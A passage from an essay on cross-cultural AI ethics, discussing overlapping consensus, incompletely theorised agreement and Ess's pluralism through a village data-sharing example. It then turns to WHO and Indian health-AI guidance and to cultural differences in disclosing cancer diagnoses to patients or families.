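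Governments can misuse the language of rights too. Coeckelbergh notes that the United States and the EU invoke human rights in their competition with China, while China emphasises social stability and rejects Western approaches. He considers nationalism a serious obstacle to a global AI ethics because it encourages governments to treat cultural differences as unbridgeable. An official who wants to avoid negotiating can blame either the other side's culture or its human rights abuses.

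### How much of the disagreement is misunderstanding?

Some apparent conflicts between cultures come from bad information. Jecker and Nakazawa cite Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020), who argue that misunderstanding, more than disagreement, causes distrust between North America and East Asia over AI ethics.

Translation can produce such misunderstandings. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to become "a primary AI innovation center of the world" by 2030, meaning one of the leading centers. Some English versions changed this to "the world's primary AI innovation center", which helped make the plan seem like a threat. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, then told an audience that the Chinese government had said it would dominate the AI industries.

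A larger error was that many Western accounts of China's social credit system described a single score for each of the country's 1.4 billion citizens. The system was really a collection of separate schemes, some aimed at fraud and corruption. Western writers also often assumed that China cared little about data privacy, although by 2020 its government had banned more than a hundred apps for privacy violations. Chinese discussions of "Western" privacy contained mistakes too. They often focused on the United States and missed how much its laws differ from Europe's.

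Correcting these errors would not remove every disagreement. A ban on intrusive apps, for example, limits companies but does not show how far the state limits its own surveillance. Chinese and European governments also differ over how the individual, society and the state should relate to one another, and better translation would not change that. But it would help people see which disagreements are real. It would also take less work than renegotiating a framework. English speakers would need to do much of the correcting, since Chinese researchers are far more likely to read English than English-speaking researchers are to read Chinese.

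### What would the frameworks have to change?

The argument from origin gives drafters a reason to explain what each principle protects, so that readers from other backgrounds can judge it, but it does not require drafters to remove any principle. A committee that can defend a principle only by calling it obvious should reconsider that principle.

Answering the content argument would require adding to the frameworks. Drafters could restore the idea of collective privacy that disappeared from UNESCO's text, and ask developers to assess damage to relationships as well as to individuals. They could also let patients involve their families in decisions about their data, with the patient keeping the right to refuse. None of these additions would weaken the protection of someone who wanted to decide alone. The choice is harder when a community wants authority over members who object, and the arguments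 from Ubuntu do not show that the community should have that authority.

To meet the power objection, organisations would have to change their procedures, even if most of the principles stayed the same. They could pay for participants from poorer countries to attend, accept comments in more languages and involve communities separately from their governments. They could also publish what happened to each objection, which IEEE did not do for its Japanese reviewers. Most importantly, newcomers would need the power to amend or block a text, because otherwise a more diverse committee could still produce the document its original members wanted.

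So far, the effectiveness argument is a better reason to run trials than to write new principles. An organisation could test a framework in several countries before recommending it worldwide, to find out whether any failures came from the values, the wording or a lack of inspectors.

Any framework that makes room for local values also needs a way to keep governments from using those values as an excuse. It could require a government that appeals to culture to show that the people affected, including women and minorities, hold the value in question and can disagree without being punished. Some governments would refuse this test. Their refusal would be a good reason not to take their word for the cultural claim, though it would not prove the claim false.

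## Can cultures share principles while disagreeing about what justifies them?

People often follow the same rule for different reasons. One person may leave a colleague's letters unopened because the colleague has a right to privacy, and another because prying is shameful. Several philosophers hope cultures can share principles in this way, which would avoid both forcing one moral theory on everyone and giving up on common rules. Such agreement is possible, but people's reasons affect how they apply a rule, so they may still disagree in hard cases.

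### A dispute over phone data

Suppose a village of 400 adults needs a clinic. A phone company offers the council six months of residents' location records, which would show planners how people travel. The council agrees on everyone's behalf, but one resident refuses to share hers.

People from different cultures can agree that privacy deserves protection but give different reasons for it. A Kantian might say that people who can make their own decisions should control what others learn about them. A Confucian might want to protect families from exposure and preserve trust between neighbours. Ess's *East–West Perspectives on Privacy, Ethical Pluralism and Global Information Ethics* describes Soraj Hongladarom's argument that Buddhists, who deny that there is a permanent self, can still treat the self as real for everyday purposes. Buddhism makes each person responsible for their own liberation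 and teaches compassion, so a Buddhist society has reason to protect individuals' privacy. Hongladarom adds that laws and technical safeguards do not remove the egoism and greed that lead people to violate privacy.

These reasons may lead to different views of the council's decision. A Kantian would probably want the resident's own consent, but might accept some public duties without it, such as answering a census. A Confucian might trust a council that looked after the villagers well, though Confucians also expect people to object when those in authority go wrong. A Buddhist might ask whether the company is acting out of greed and whether the resident is afraid. Others in each tradition could disagree with these readings.

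### Rawls: one set of principles, many reasons

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) asked how a democracy can stay united when its citizens hold opposing religious and philosophical views. He thought such diversity was permanent in a free society, because only an oppressive state could keep everyone committed to a single doctrine. He therefore looked for principles that apply only to a society's main institutions and draw on ideas familiar in democratic life, such as the idea that citizens are free and equal. An overlapping consensus exists when people with opposing doctrines all accept these principles on moral grounds.

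In Rawls's example, some citizens accept the principles because their religion teaches toleration. Others accept them because they follow Kant or Mill and value autonomy or individuality. The rest have no wider doctrine, but think that political values such as liberty and equality normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. Rawls compares the principles to theorems that people can reach from different premises.

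He distinguishes this consensus from a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it is useful. The test is whether a group would still support the principles if it became dominant. Toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century would have failed this test, because both believed that a ruler should suppress false religion.

Rawls permits any doctrine, as long as it is consistent with the principles. He doubts that utilitarianism always is, because restricting some people's liberties might increase total welfare.

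In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel considered an overlapping consensus on human rights as one way to choose values for AI. Ess (2020), in *Interpretative Pros Hen Pluralism*, also sees this kind of pluralism in EU and IEEE work on AI. But Rawls wrote about constitutional democracies and drew his principles from a political tradition that many countries lack, though he thought philosophers could later try to extend them to relations between states. Applying overlapping consensus to global AI ethics therefore requires another source of shared ideas, and human rights treaties are the obvious candidate.

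In the village, Rawls's approach would require the council to give reasons that all the residents could assess, using common sense and uncontroversial science. "The clinic should be close to where people already travel" would qualify, but "the self is an illusion, so nobody has any privacy to lose" would not. The council cannot override the resident's refusal if control over one's location data is a basic liberty, but it may have the authority to do so if sharing the data is an ordinary planning decision. Rawls's account does not settle which it is, so people who accept all his principles could still disagree about the resident's refusal.

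### Sunstein: agreeing on what to do

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, described another way for people to cooperate without settling their deepest differences. People in legal disputes often agree on a result and a modest reason for it, but not on the underlying theory. If an abstract principle divides them, they discuss something more specific. Sunstein thinks this helps keep society stable and lets people with different views show one another respect. In his lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, he suggests that such agreements also play a large part in democratic discussion and other areas of social life.

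In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) distinguishes agreements on abstract phrases, such as "freedom of speech", which help people write a constitution, from agreements on particular rules and practices, which help them live under it. Most AI ethics frameworks consist of abstract phrases, such as "fairness". A hospital committee whose members hold different theories of fairness could still reach a particular agreement, such as approving a diagnostic tool for adults but not for children.

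In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed an incompletely theorised agreement on AI policy between people who worry mainly about immediate harms and people who worry mainly about long-term risks. Both groups could support the same policy without deciding which danger matters more. Stix and Maas were writing about a division between communities of experts, but cultures could try the same approach.

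The villagers could stop arguing about who owns location data and ask what the planners need. To choose a site, the planners probably need to know how many people use each road at each hour, not where any one person goes. The company could leave out the resident's records and give the council only totals for the other 399 people. The Kantian could accept this because nobody would use the resident's data without her consent. The Confucian could accept it because the council would still provide for the village without humiliating her, and the Buddhist because it would spare her distress. All of them could also give the same reason, that the village can plan its clinic without her records.

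This solution works because one refusal has almost no effect on the planners' totals. If 160 people refused, most of them from the poorest part of the village, the totals could lead the planners to put the clinic in the wrong place. The villagers would then have to weigh the right to refuse against the need for good data, which is the abstract question they had avoided. Sunstein's approach also sets no moral limit in advance. The people who have to accept the result decide what is acceptable, and they could agree on something unjust, especially if they left the resident out of the discussion.

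### Ess: one norm, different interpretations

Ess allows the content of a shared principle to vary, as well as the reasons for it. He calls his position *pros hen* pluralism, from Aristotle's Greek phrase for "towards one". Aristotle noticed that a word can have several meanings that all refer to one central idea. An apple is healthy because it contributes to health, while an appetite is healthy because it is a sign of health. By contrast, the two meanings of "bat", an animal and a piece of sports equipment, are unrelated.

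Ess thinks that cultures can share a moral norm but interpret it differently. In 2000, he and a committee of 20, with members from Japan, Malaysia, Thailand and Western countries, began to write ethical guidelines for internet research. They learned that Norway restricted recording people in public much more tightly than the United States did. Ess argued that both countries' rules prioritized what the people concerned expected, so the rules could be two interpretations of one norm. He later applied the same reasoning to privacy, which Germany and the United States protect mainly for individuals, and China and Thailand mainly for families or groups.

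Ess relies on *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, to decide whether a practice really is an interpretation of a norm. Phronesis is the ability, developed through experience, to judge particular cases well. Ess compares it to the skill of Plato's ship's pilot, who notices mistakes and corrects course. There is no formula for this judgment, and he expects wise people to disagree.

Ess prefers this approach to an overlapping consensus because people who insist on identical common ground may dehumanise those who do not share it. He also says Rawls's idea supports a *modus vivendi* in which groups live side by side with little contact. This is unfair to Rawls, who argued at length that an overlapping consensus is more than a truce. But Ess is right that Rawls asks citizens to share principles of justice and does not require them to learn from one another's cultures.

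Ess developed his pluralism for information technology in general, and Coeckelbergh has since applied it to AI. In the village, people would have to ask whether the council's decision protects privacy or ignores it. If the villagers think of privacy mainly as protection from outsiders, and the council forbids the company to sell the data or pass it to the police, the decision might be a reasonable group interpretation of privacy. If the council let the company do whatever it liked with the records, it would be hard to call the decision an interpretation of privacy.

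It is harder to say whether the council can override the resident and still be protecting privacy, and people with good judgement could disagree. When Pak-Hang Wong objected that this kind of pluralism cannot resolve conflicts, Ess agreed that people must sometimes take a stand. Like Kant, Ess starts from human freedom, which he thinks supports rights to privacy and to disobey. That suggests he would side with the resident, but his reason would come from Kant, not from pluralism. A Confucian who accepted the council's interpretation could fairly ask why Kant's view should decide the matter.

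The local interpretation may also be changing. Ess reports that young people in Japan, Thailand and China increasingly insist on individual privacy, contrary to older ideas there. If the resident is one of many who think this way, the council cannot assume that the villagers still share its view of privacy. Ess also accepts that some conflicts have no pluralist solution, citing a Thai scholar's warning that the country's tradition of state surveillance may prevent privacy from ever becoming a legal right.

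### Agreeing on harms and procedures

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* asks countries to agree on harms and procedures and leaves them more freedom over values. The Compact is a non-binding agreement on digital technology that UN member states adopted in September 2024. The paper came out that November, but the argument in it dates from before the adoption. It proposes two principles:

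1. **Consensus on benefits and harms.** Countries identify the main benefits and harms of AI, including those that matter most in particular regions, without prescribing one detailed policy for everyone.
2. **Consensus on procedure.** An inclusive international process then sets essential standards, which regions can adapt.

The order matters because a standard cannot deal with a harm that nobody has recognised. The paper calls for the UN to enforce the standards, or at least for member states to rebuke those that break them. Under its proposal, the EU could contribute its experience of writing rules but could not act as both "a player and a referee". If countries cannot reach a consensus, the paper suggests that regions develop AI suited to their own needs.

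One of the paper's proposals is that countries recognise that groups, as well as individuals, may have rights over data. This would help the village against a company that took its location records without asking the council. It would not help much with a dispute inside the village, because the paper does not explain what should happen when a member disagrees with the group. If the UN process accepted the council as the village's representative, the resident might never get a say.

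### Finding values through dialogue

Coeckelbergh thinks people should find common ground through respectful dialogue rather than fix it in advance. That common ground could include human rights alongside other values. He draws on Raimon Panikkar, who held that no culture is complete on its own, and on John Dewey, who saw ethics as a process of experiment. The villagers could follow Dewey by trying the data-sharing for a month without the resident's records, then meeting to discuss what went wrong.

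Coeckelbergh's relational ethics also asks people to consider animals and the environment. His example is New Zealand's Whanganui River, which has legal personhood based on the Māori view that all life is interconnected. If the new clinic needed a road through a forest, this approach would make the forest part of the discussion. But it would not settle who can consent to sharing the phone data, and dialogue gives no answer if people still disagree when the planners have to choose a site.

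Coeckelbergh suggests a fallback argument, based on Hobbes, in case nationalism prevents such dialogue between governments. States that share no moral beliefs could still accept a few global rules on AI, because unrestrained competition would leave them all worse off. This might work between countries that can seriously harm one another, but it offers little to the resident, who has nothing to bargain with.

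Younas goes further and rejects the choice between universalism and relativism. In his view, values take shape as cultures exchange ideas, rather than being finished beforehand and then compared. He calls this process "cultural co-genesis". People from different traditions should therefore have an equal say from the start in choosing a framework's vocabulary and priorities. In the village, the resident and the council might arrive at a rule that neither had thought of. For example, the village could collectively control outsiders' access to the data, while any adult could withdraw their own records.

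Younas gives an attractive account of how people develop new ideas through dialogue, but it does not settle whether those ideas are right. Men from two cultures might talk for years and conclude together that women need no say over their data. To call that conclusion wrong, a critic would need a standard other than whether it came from dialogue. Younas could object that the women did not take part on equal terms, but then the dialogue would depend on equality as a value rather than produce it. He also offers no single method, so a village that could not agree would not know what to do next.

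| Position | What people share | What may vary | Who or what sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping consensus | Principles for a society's main institutions | The reasons for them | The principles themselves |
| Incompletely theorised agreement | A result and a modest reason, or an abstract phrase | Deeper theories | Whoever has to accept the result |
| Ess's pluralism | A norm that everyone refers to | Its interpretation, as well as the reasons for it | Practical wisdom, open to correction |
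| Consensus on harms and procedure | A list of harms and benefits, and a way to set standards | Regional laws and uses | An international process, ideally with UN enforcement |
| Coeckelbergh's relational ethics | A commitment to dialogue | Almost any value, at the start | The participants, or a minimal contract if dialogue fails |
| Cultural co-genesis | Values that emerge from exchange | What each tradition contributes | Left open, apart from equal participation |

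### Is the agreement only a truce?

Critics can object that weaker parties accept principles because of economic pressure. According to Ess, China agreed to international protections for people in medical research, which were alien to its earlier medical practice, because they were a condition of joining the World Trade Organization. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a similar complaint about EU digital rules, which poorer countries must follow or lose trade. If these countries would abandon the rules as soon as they could do so without losing trade, the agreement fails Rawls's test.

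Rawls had to answer a related worry, that a dominant group could design the shared principles to suit itself. According to a summary of *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus*, he replied that the principles presuppose no particular religion or philosophy and rest on citizens' shared understanding of their basic rights. This reply is more convincing within a democracy, where citizens at least have equal votes, than between countries with very unequal power.

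But a truce can still do good, since a patient in a Chinese medical trial benefits from the protections regardless of why the government accepted them. Rawls also thought that people who first accept toleration as a truce could come to value it for its own sake over generations.

The same problem could arise in the village if the council decides who gets farmland. The resident might give in and agree, but nobody could infer much about her views from that. She would be freer to refuse if she could withdraw through the phone company without the council knowing.

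### Do abstract principles only postpone the dispute?

Everyone in the village can support "privacy" but still disagree when the council has to decide about one person's records. Rawls accepts much of this objection. He says agreement on principles is "worthless" unless people also agree on how to weigh evidence and apply the principles. By that standard, most AI ethics frameworks are incomplete, because they name privacy as a principle but don't explain how to tell whether a council can speak for its residents.

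Postponing a dispute can be sensible. People drafting a constitution may agree on "freedom of speech" and leave the details to later generations, who will have real cases to learn from. This works because constitutions usually give courts the authority to decide those cases. Most AI ethics frameworks have no equivalent, so whoever controls the AI system often decides.

Delay also burdens some people more than others. Once the company has handed over the resident's records, she cannot make them secret again, whereas the council can always add them later. This is a good reason to leave them out while the dispute continues. Doing so favours the resident for now but keeps both outcomes possible.

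### Who justifies the limit?

Each position that rules anything out depends on a moral claim. Rawls assumes citizens are free and equal, and Ess starts from human freedom. Coeckelbergh expects people to listen with respect, and Younas wants them to take part as equals. A villager who believes elders should decide for everyone might reject all four claims before the discussion began. A critic could therefore call these positions universalism with fewer rules.

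Rawls argues that accepting his principles requires much less than accepting a complete philosophy, though he does not claim that they are morally neutral. A state can tolerate several religions without declaring that none of them is true, and Rawls tries to treat philosophical theories in the same way. Ess points out that Confucian, Daoist, Buddhist and Islamic thinkers also have forms of pluralism, so the idea is not purely Western. That is a fair answer to the charge of Western bias, but thinkers in those traditions might not set the limit where he does.

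A better reply is that refusing to set any limit is also a moral choice. If outsiders say the village should settle the matter itself, the council will probably prevail, and someone still has to justify that outcome to the resident. A limit can at least rest on a modest claim, supported by reasons that people from several traditions can assess. In this case, leaving out one person's records hardly affects the plan, while sharing them could expose her irreversibly. A Kantian, a Confucian and a Buddhist could all take those reasons seriously without agreeing on what a self is. The reasons would be weaker if the village were trying to trace an epidemic and needed everyone's records.

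## How do health frameworks treat consent, family and privacy across cultures?

Medicine had a short list of shared principles decades before AI did, and people have argued for almost as long about whether that list suits every culture. The World Health Organization (WHO) built its 2021 guidance on AI around similar principles, which it regards as universal but expects people to implement differently in different places. Some disputes go deeper than implementation, such as whether the patient or the family should be told first when a scan shows cancer.

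### From medical ethics to AI ethics

*Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a 1979 textbook by the American philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, sets out four principles for doctors. They should respect patients' informed decisions (autonomy), do good (beneficence), avoid harm (non-maleficence) and treat people fairly (justice). No principle automatically outranks the others, so doctors have to weigh them when they conflict.

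In *AI4People* (2018), Luciano Floridi and colleagues compared 47 principles from six documents on AI and found that the four principles of medical ethics covered most of them. They added a fifth, explicability, because people need to know how an AI system works and who is responsible for it. The EU's expert group, which included Floridi, used much the same list but did not make beneficence a separate principle.

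Doctors train for years and can lose their licence, but people who design health AI have no such licensing, according to WHO guidance that ITU's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022) reproduces in full. WHO therefore wants programmers to accept doctors' ethical obligations when their systems take over clinical tasks, although no licensing body could enforce them.

The British doctor and philosopher Raanan Gillon (1994), in *Medical ethics*, called the four principles culturally neutral because people of any religion or moral theory could accept them. Ruiping Fan (1997), in *Self-determination vs. family-determination*, disagreed about autonomy. He argued that the Western principle gives medical decisions to the patient, while an East Asian principle gives them to the family, and that the two share no abstract core.

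Beauchamp and Childress hold that autonomy gives patients a right to decide but no duty to do so, and that a patient who leaves the decision to her family is using that right. This view covers many of the patients Fan has in mind, but it doesn't answer his stronger claim that the family has authority whether or not the patient grants it.

WHO starts from four requirements that closely match the textbook's and calls them "noncontroversial". But it concedes in a footnote on the next page that not everyone thinks Beauchamp and Childress's approach settles the matter. WHO also explains there that Beauchamp and Childress added autonomy to three principles from an earlier philosopher, W. D. Ross. "Noncontroversial" fairly describes the rule against harming patients, but not autonomy.

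### WHO's 2021 guidance

WHO set up its expert group in September 2019, according to WHO's *Health Ethics & Governance*. Of the 21 members named in the guidance, seven worked in Asia, five in Europe, four in Africa, three in the United States or Canada, and one each in Chile and New Zealand. Thirteen therefore worked outside Europe, the United States and Canada, compared with four of the 22 members of the committee that wrote IEEE's General Principles. The WHO group included Arisa Ema, who had organised the Japanese workshops on IEEE's first draft. The group agreed on six principles by consensus.

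| WHO principle | What it asks for | Closest principle of medical ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Protect autonomy | Human control of medical decisions, privacy and valid consent | Autonomy |
| Promote well-being, safety and the public interest | Proof of safety and accuracy before use, and monitoring afterwards | Beneficence and non-maleficence |
| Ensure transparency, explainability and intelligibility | Published information, and explanations that suit the listener | None directly |
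| Foster responsibility and accountability | Clear responsibility for errors, and redress for people harmed | None directly |
| Ensure inclusiveness and equity | The widest appropriate access, without bias | Justice |
| Promote responsive and sustainable AI | Regular checks that a system meets a real need, and limits on its environmental cost | None directly |

WHO also relies on human rights, which it describes as a baseline that governments enforce through their own laws. It acknowledges that some governments have not joined the main treaties or have recorded reservations about them. WHO wants governments to ban or restrict AI that would violate human rights. But it thinks further ethical debate is still needed, because several considerations often have to be balanced.

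WHO holds that its principles are universal but that "their implementation may differ according to the cultural, religious and other social context". It recommends asking the public which forms of AI are culturally acceptable, hiring people from different cultures, and collecting training data that suit the community.

A ministry of health that followed this advice would know whom to ask, but it would still have to decide which differences count as implementation. Translating a consent form clearly counts, but asking a son for consent in place of his mother, when she is capable of deciding, looks more like replacing the principle. Fan thinks that cultures differ on the principle itself, while WHO assumes that they differ only in how to implement it.

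### Missing data and missing doctors

Much of WHO's discussion of differences between countries concerns resources and data. ITU's text includes estimates that 860 million people had no electricity, 600 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Some countries have too few doctors, no data protection law or no regulator able to assess an AI system. WHO also warns against diagnosing large numbers of people who then cannot get treatment.

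One of its examples is a highly accurate system for detecting skin cancer. Its developers had trained it on images of fair-skinned people in Australia, Europe and the United States, so it was unsuitable for people with darker skin. Those patients want an accurate diagnosis as much as anyone else does, so the remedy is better data and testing rather than a change of principle.

A system could read every patient's scan perfectly and still send the result to someone the patient did not want to know it, because better data does not determine who should hear a diagnosis. Developers who count both accuracy and disclosure as "local context" may collect more scans and believe they have dealt with culture.

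Circumstances can also change how much risk is acceptable, as with India's principle of "innovation over restraint". WHO accepts that a tool might be worth using where patients would otherwise get a wrong diagnosis or none, even if its risks would outweigh its benefits in a rich country.

Language falls between the two categories. If an app doesn't support a patient's language, funding can pay to add it. But a translator may have to choose between a blunt word for cancer and a gentler one, and that choice depends on what the patient wants to hear.

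### Chatbots and the Indian guidelines

WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (January 2024) gives guidance on large multi-modal models, which can take in and produce several kinds of material, such as text and images. It keeps the six principles and the same expert group.

WHO's main warning about differences between countries again concerns data. If a ministry in a low-income country asks a model how to treat a disease, the model may recommend an approach that works only in a rich country. WHO also reports experiments in which a chatbot gave inconsistent moral advice and still influenced users' judgements, even when they knew it was a chatbot. Such advice could sway families who ask a chatbot whether to tell a parent about a diagnosis.

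On consent, WHO worries that patients or their caregivers may be unable to refuse AI once a clinic can no longer provide care without it. A later paper, *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, describes a 2025 version of WHO's guidance that recommends transparency, accountability, human oversight, and protection for autonomy and privacy, all themes already in the 2024 edition.

The Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR), the government's medical research body, issued its *Ethical guidelines for application of artificial intelligence in biomedical research and healthcare* in 2023. The guidelines are for developers, clinicians, ethics committees and funders, among others. They include sections on ethics review and informed consent, and ICMR plans to update them as the field changes.

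The principle of autonomy in India's official ICMR guidelines puts the individual patient first, although writers on medical ethics often describe Indian families as heavily involved in medical decisions. As the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva's *ICMR Releases Ethical Guidelines for AI in Healthcare and Biomedical research* (2023) summarises it, the principle gives patients control over decisions involving AI and lets them reject the technology. WHO had earlier told health ministries to let patients refuse AI. The similarity may reflect shared membership as well as shared values, since Roli Mathur of ICMR sat on WHO's expert group.

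### Privacy International's criticism

WHO asked Privacy International, a campaign group, to review its 2021 guidance. In *Our analysis of the WHO report on Ethics and Governance*, the group praised WHO for starting from human rights and for describing bias and other risks in detail. It mainly criticized WHO for not challenging the assumption that AI makes health care more efficient, for which the group saw little evidence. It wanted every health application to undergo at least a human rights impact assessment, and it wanted regulators to be ready to ban some applications. It also argued that ethical guidance cannot replace enforced laws.

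One of Privacy International's concerns is that public bodies lose control of systems they buy from companies. Its concerns are not complaints about Western values, but this one also affects cultural adaptation. A hospital that wants to change who receives a result may find that only the supplier can alter the software.

### Who hears about the cancer first?

In a hypothetical hospital, an AI system reads scans and sends patients the results in plain language without waiting for a doctor. By the time of its 2024 guidance, WHO knew that American health systems were testing a similar use, in which models drafted replies to patients' messages and doctors edited them.

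An AI system is about to message a 70-year-old woman on her phone after a scan showed advanced cancer. She is fully capable of making decisions. In her community, families expect the doctor to speak first to an adult child, who then decides how much to tell the parent and when. Her son assumes the doctor will speak to him first.

WHO's autonomy principle requires that humans, rather than machines, "remain in full control of health-care systems and medical decisions". This is a good reason for a doctor to check the message, but it does not help decide between the woman and her son, because both are human. The rest of the principle is more helpful because it requires privacy, confidentiality and informed consent. One basic requirement behind it is respect for people's interest in making decisions about their own lives, including their health care.

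On an individual reading, the result belongs to the woman. The hospital should tell her, and should tell her son only if she agrees. She needs the information to choose a treatment, arrange her affairs or decide how to spend her remaining time. But the hospital does not have to send the news at midnight, when nobody can answer her questions, or force it on her. WHO quotes the Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on medicine and human rights, which gives people a right to know what others have learned about their health and a right not to know.

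Relational autonomy is the view that people develop and use their ability to decide through their relationships. The philosophers Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected several versions of it in *Relational Autonomy* (2000). On this view, the woman may be living by her own values when she lets her son hear first. Perhaps she trusts him to ask better questions, or finds bad news easier to bear from him. Insisting that she read the message alone would then show little respect for her decision.

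Under relational autonomy, families can still be wrong. Many of its defenders are feminist philosophers, who point out that relationships can also damage a person's ability to decide. If the son controls his mother's money and she is afraid to contradict him, her silence is poor evidence of what she wants. Fan's family-determination would give the son and the rest of the family authority from the start, whereas a relational approach involves checking whether the relationship supports her judgement.

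### When the family decides by default

The hospital could instead program the system to message a relative first whenever a patient came from a community like hers. If she would have wanted that anyway, she would hear the news the same way as if she had chosen it, but assuming her preference is still a different policy from letting her choose.

When a hospital sends a patient's results to her family by default, she may not know there is a decision she could change, as she would if she had made it herself. Most defaults leave some visible sign, such as a phone bill that charges for a service the customer never ordered. But a patient who doesn't know the hospital has her result can't object to its being sent to someone else.

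The difference is clearer if she can ask the system questions such as "Do I have cancer?" If she chose to let her son hear first, the system can answer honestly that the result has arrived, that she asked for him to receive it first, and that she can see it now if she prefers. Under a family default, an honest answer would defeat the policy, so the designers would have to make the system evade the question or lie.

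Some legal systems allow doctors to inform the family instead of the patient. China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, requires medical staff to explain an illness to the patient, but allows them to explain it to close relatives if telling the patient is impossible or inappropriate. Much depends on who decides whether telling the patient is inappropriate. A doctor who knows the patient can at least consider her case, while a software rule would treat everyone in her category alike.

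Fan could rightly object that asking the woman is not neutral either, because the question assumes that she can decide who has authority. But she is the one who is ill, and asking lets her confirm her family's role, while a family default gives her no comparable way to reject it.

### What patients and families prefer

Doctors' attitudes to telling patients they have cancer have changed quickly, even within one country. In *What to Tell Cancer Patients* (1961), Donald Oken reported that about 90% of doctors surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell them. When Dennis Novack and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to doctors at another American hospital for *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (1979), 97% preferred to tell them. Differences between the two hospitals probably don't explain such a large change, so telling the patient first is a fairly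 recent custom in American medicine.

People in the same city can also disagree. In *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), Leslie Blackhall and colleagues surveyed 800 people aged 65 or over in the Los Angeles area, 200 from each of four groups.

| Group | Would tell a patient about metastatic cancer | Would tell a patient about a terminal prognosis |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 88% | 63% |
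| European American | 87% | 69% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% |
| Korean American | 47% | 35% |

The groups differ widely, so a hospital would be wrong to assume that culture makes no difference. But the Korean Americans were split almost evenly over telling a patient about the cancer, so any rule based on their ethnicity would go against the views of about half of them.

Patients and relatives may also want different things. *The Attitudes of Cancer Patients and Their Families Toward the Disclosure of Terminal Illness* (2004), by Young Ho Yun and colleagues, surveyed both groups in South Korea and found that 96% of patients thought a patient should be told of a terminal illness, compared with 77% of family members. Among older Korean Americans nine years earlier, the figure was 35%. The South Korean patients and the Korean Americans differed in age, health and country, so the figures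 do not measure a trend, but they show that knowing a patient is Korean is a poor guide to what that patient wants.

These surveys mostly asked what should happen to patients in general, which may differ from what respondents would want for themselves. For example, someone may think patients should be told their results and still want her son with her when she receives her own.

### Designing the message

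| Design | Patient who wants to hear first | Patient who wants the family to hear first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message the patient automatically | Gets her wish | Learns the news in a way she did not want | Nobody can take the message back |
| Message the family automatically | May not learn that a result exists | Gets her wish | May require deception |
| Ask every patient before testing | Gets her wish | Gets her wish | Patients may feel pressure or change their minds |
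| Hold serious results for a doctor | Waits for the doctor | Can tell the doctor her wishes | Delay where doctors are scarce |

Hospitals do best to ask every patient, before testing, who should hear the diagnosis and who should choose the treatment. If staff asked only after finding something serious, asking would reveal that the news was bad. They should ask as a routine part of registration, and ask patients alone, because a relative's presence might determine the answer. A patient should also be able to treat the two decisions differently, for example by letting her son hear the diagnosis first but choosing the treatment herself.

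Adding a short hold on serious results would protect patients who never answered the question, because a doctor could first ask them how much they want to know. The hold needs a time limit, because a delay can make a patient miss treatment or a chance to say goodbye. In a hospital with very few doctors, a trained nurse might have to speak to the patient instead.

Many families share a phone, so a notification that says "Your oncology result is ready" could disclose the illness. The system could instead send only a request to contact the hospital. Privacy International has warned about dependence on suppliers, so before buying a system, hospitals should check that their own staff can change these settings.

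### Privacy within the family and beyond it

Families can threaten privacy as well as provide support. In 2017 the province of Salta in Argentina agreed with Microsoft to use AI to predict which adolescents would become pregnant. In a case study for WHO, reproduced in ITU's edition, Maria Paz Canales reports that the system made these predictions without consent from the adolescents or their parents. Asking parents for consent would have helped only partly, because a girl could suffer at home if her parents learned of the prediction. The prediction might also have been wrong. The developers claimed 86% accuracy, but they had tested the system on almost the same data they used to train it.

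Genetic data make it hard to separate one person's privacy from a family's. WHO notes that a genome may be impossible to anonymise completely, because researchers can infer whose it is if they know the identity and partial genetic sequence of that person's relatives. A woman who gives her genome to an AI company therefore also reveals something about her brother. Under an individual view of autonomy he has no say in her decision, while under a relational view she has a reason to talk to him first, though he could not necessarily veto it.

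Countries also set different defaults for sharing records outside the family. Hospitals in Japan can pass patients' records to accredited companies if they first inform the patients and let them opt out. The companies then anonymise the data and charge researchers, drug companies and government agencies for access. In 2020 the EU proposed its own scheme for collecting data in the public interest, called "data altruism", so a Japanese preference for the community over the individual may not explain Japan's approach.

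Opinions about sharing patient data can shift after a single discussion. At workshops in the United Kingdom, 18% of participants initially thought it acceptable to share anonymised patient data with companies for purposes other than direct care, and 45% did afterwards. Many of those in favour wanted the public health service to administer the data and the public to benefit. Treating the first figure as the British view of privacy would miss the conditions under which people were willing to share.

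### Do Japanese people welcome care robots?

Care robots include machines that lift patients, sensors that detect falls and talking companions for lonely people. In 2020 the United Nations human rights office noted that robots could help older people but might also dehumanise their care, reduce their independence and threaten their privacy. People often say that the Japanese mind these dangers less, and Jecker and Nakazawa made a similar argument about robots in general, drawing on Japanese popular culture.

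Surveys give some support to this claim. In a 2013 survey by Japan's Cabinet Office, about 65% of respondents said that if they needed care, they would like their carers to use robots. In the European Commission's *Public Attitudes Towards Robots* (2012), 60% of people in the EU wanted to ban robots from caring for children, older people and people with disabilities. But the questions were very different. A person might be happy for a nurse to use a lifting machine and still want to ban a robot that replaced the nurse.

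Studies that asked people in different countries the same questions found less support for the stereotype that Japanese people are especially fond of robots. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues surveyed 467 people in seven countries for *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo on their attitude towards robots* (2007). The Americans had the most positive attitudes, and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. About half the participants came from online communities for owners and fans of Sony's robot dog, so they were hardly typical of their countries. In *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (2009), Karl MacDorman and colleagues compared staff at a Japanese and an American university. The Japanese staff had more experience with robots, but in tests of automatic associations, both groups associated pleasant things more strongly with humans than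 with robots.

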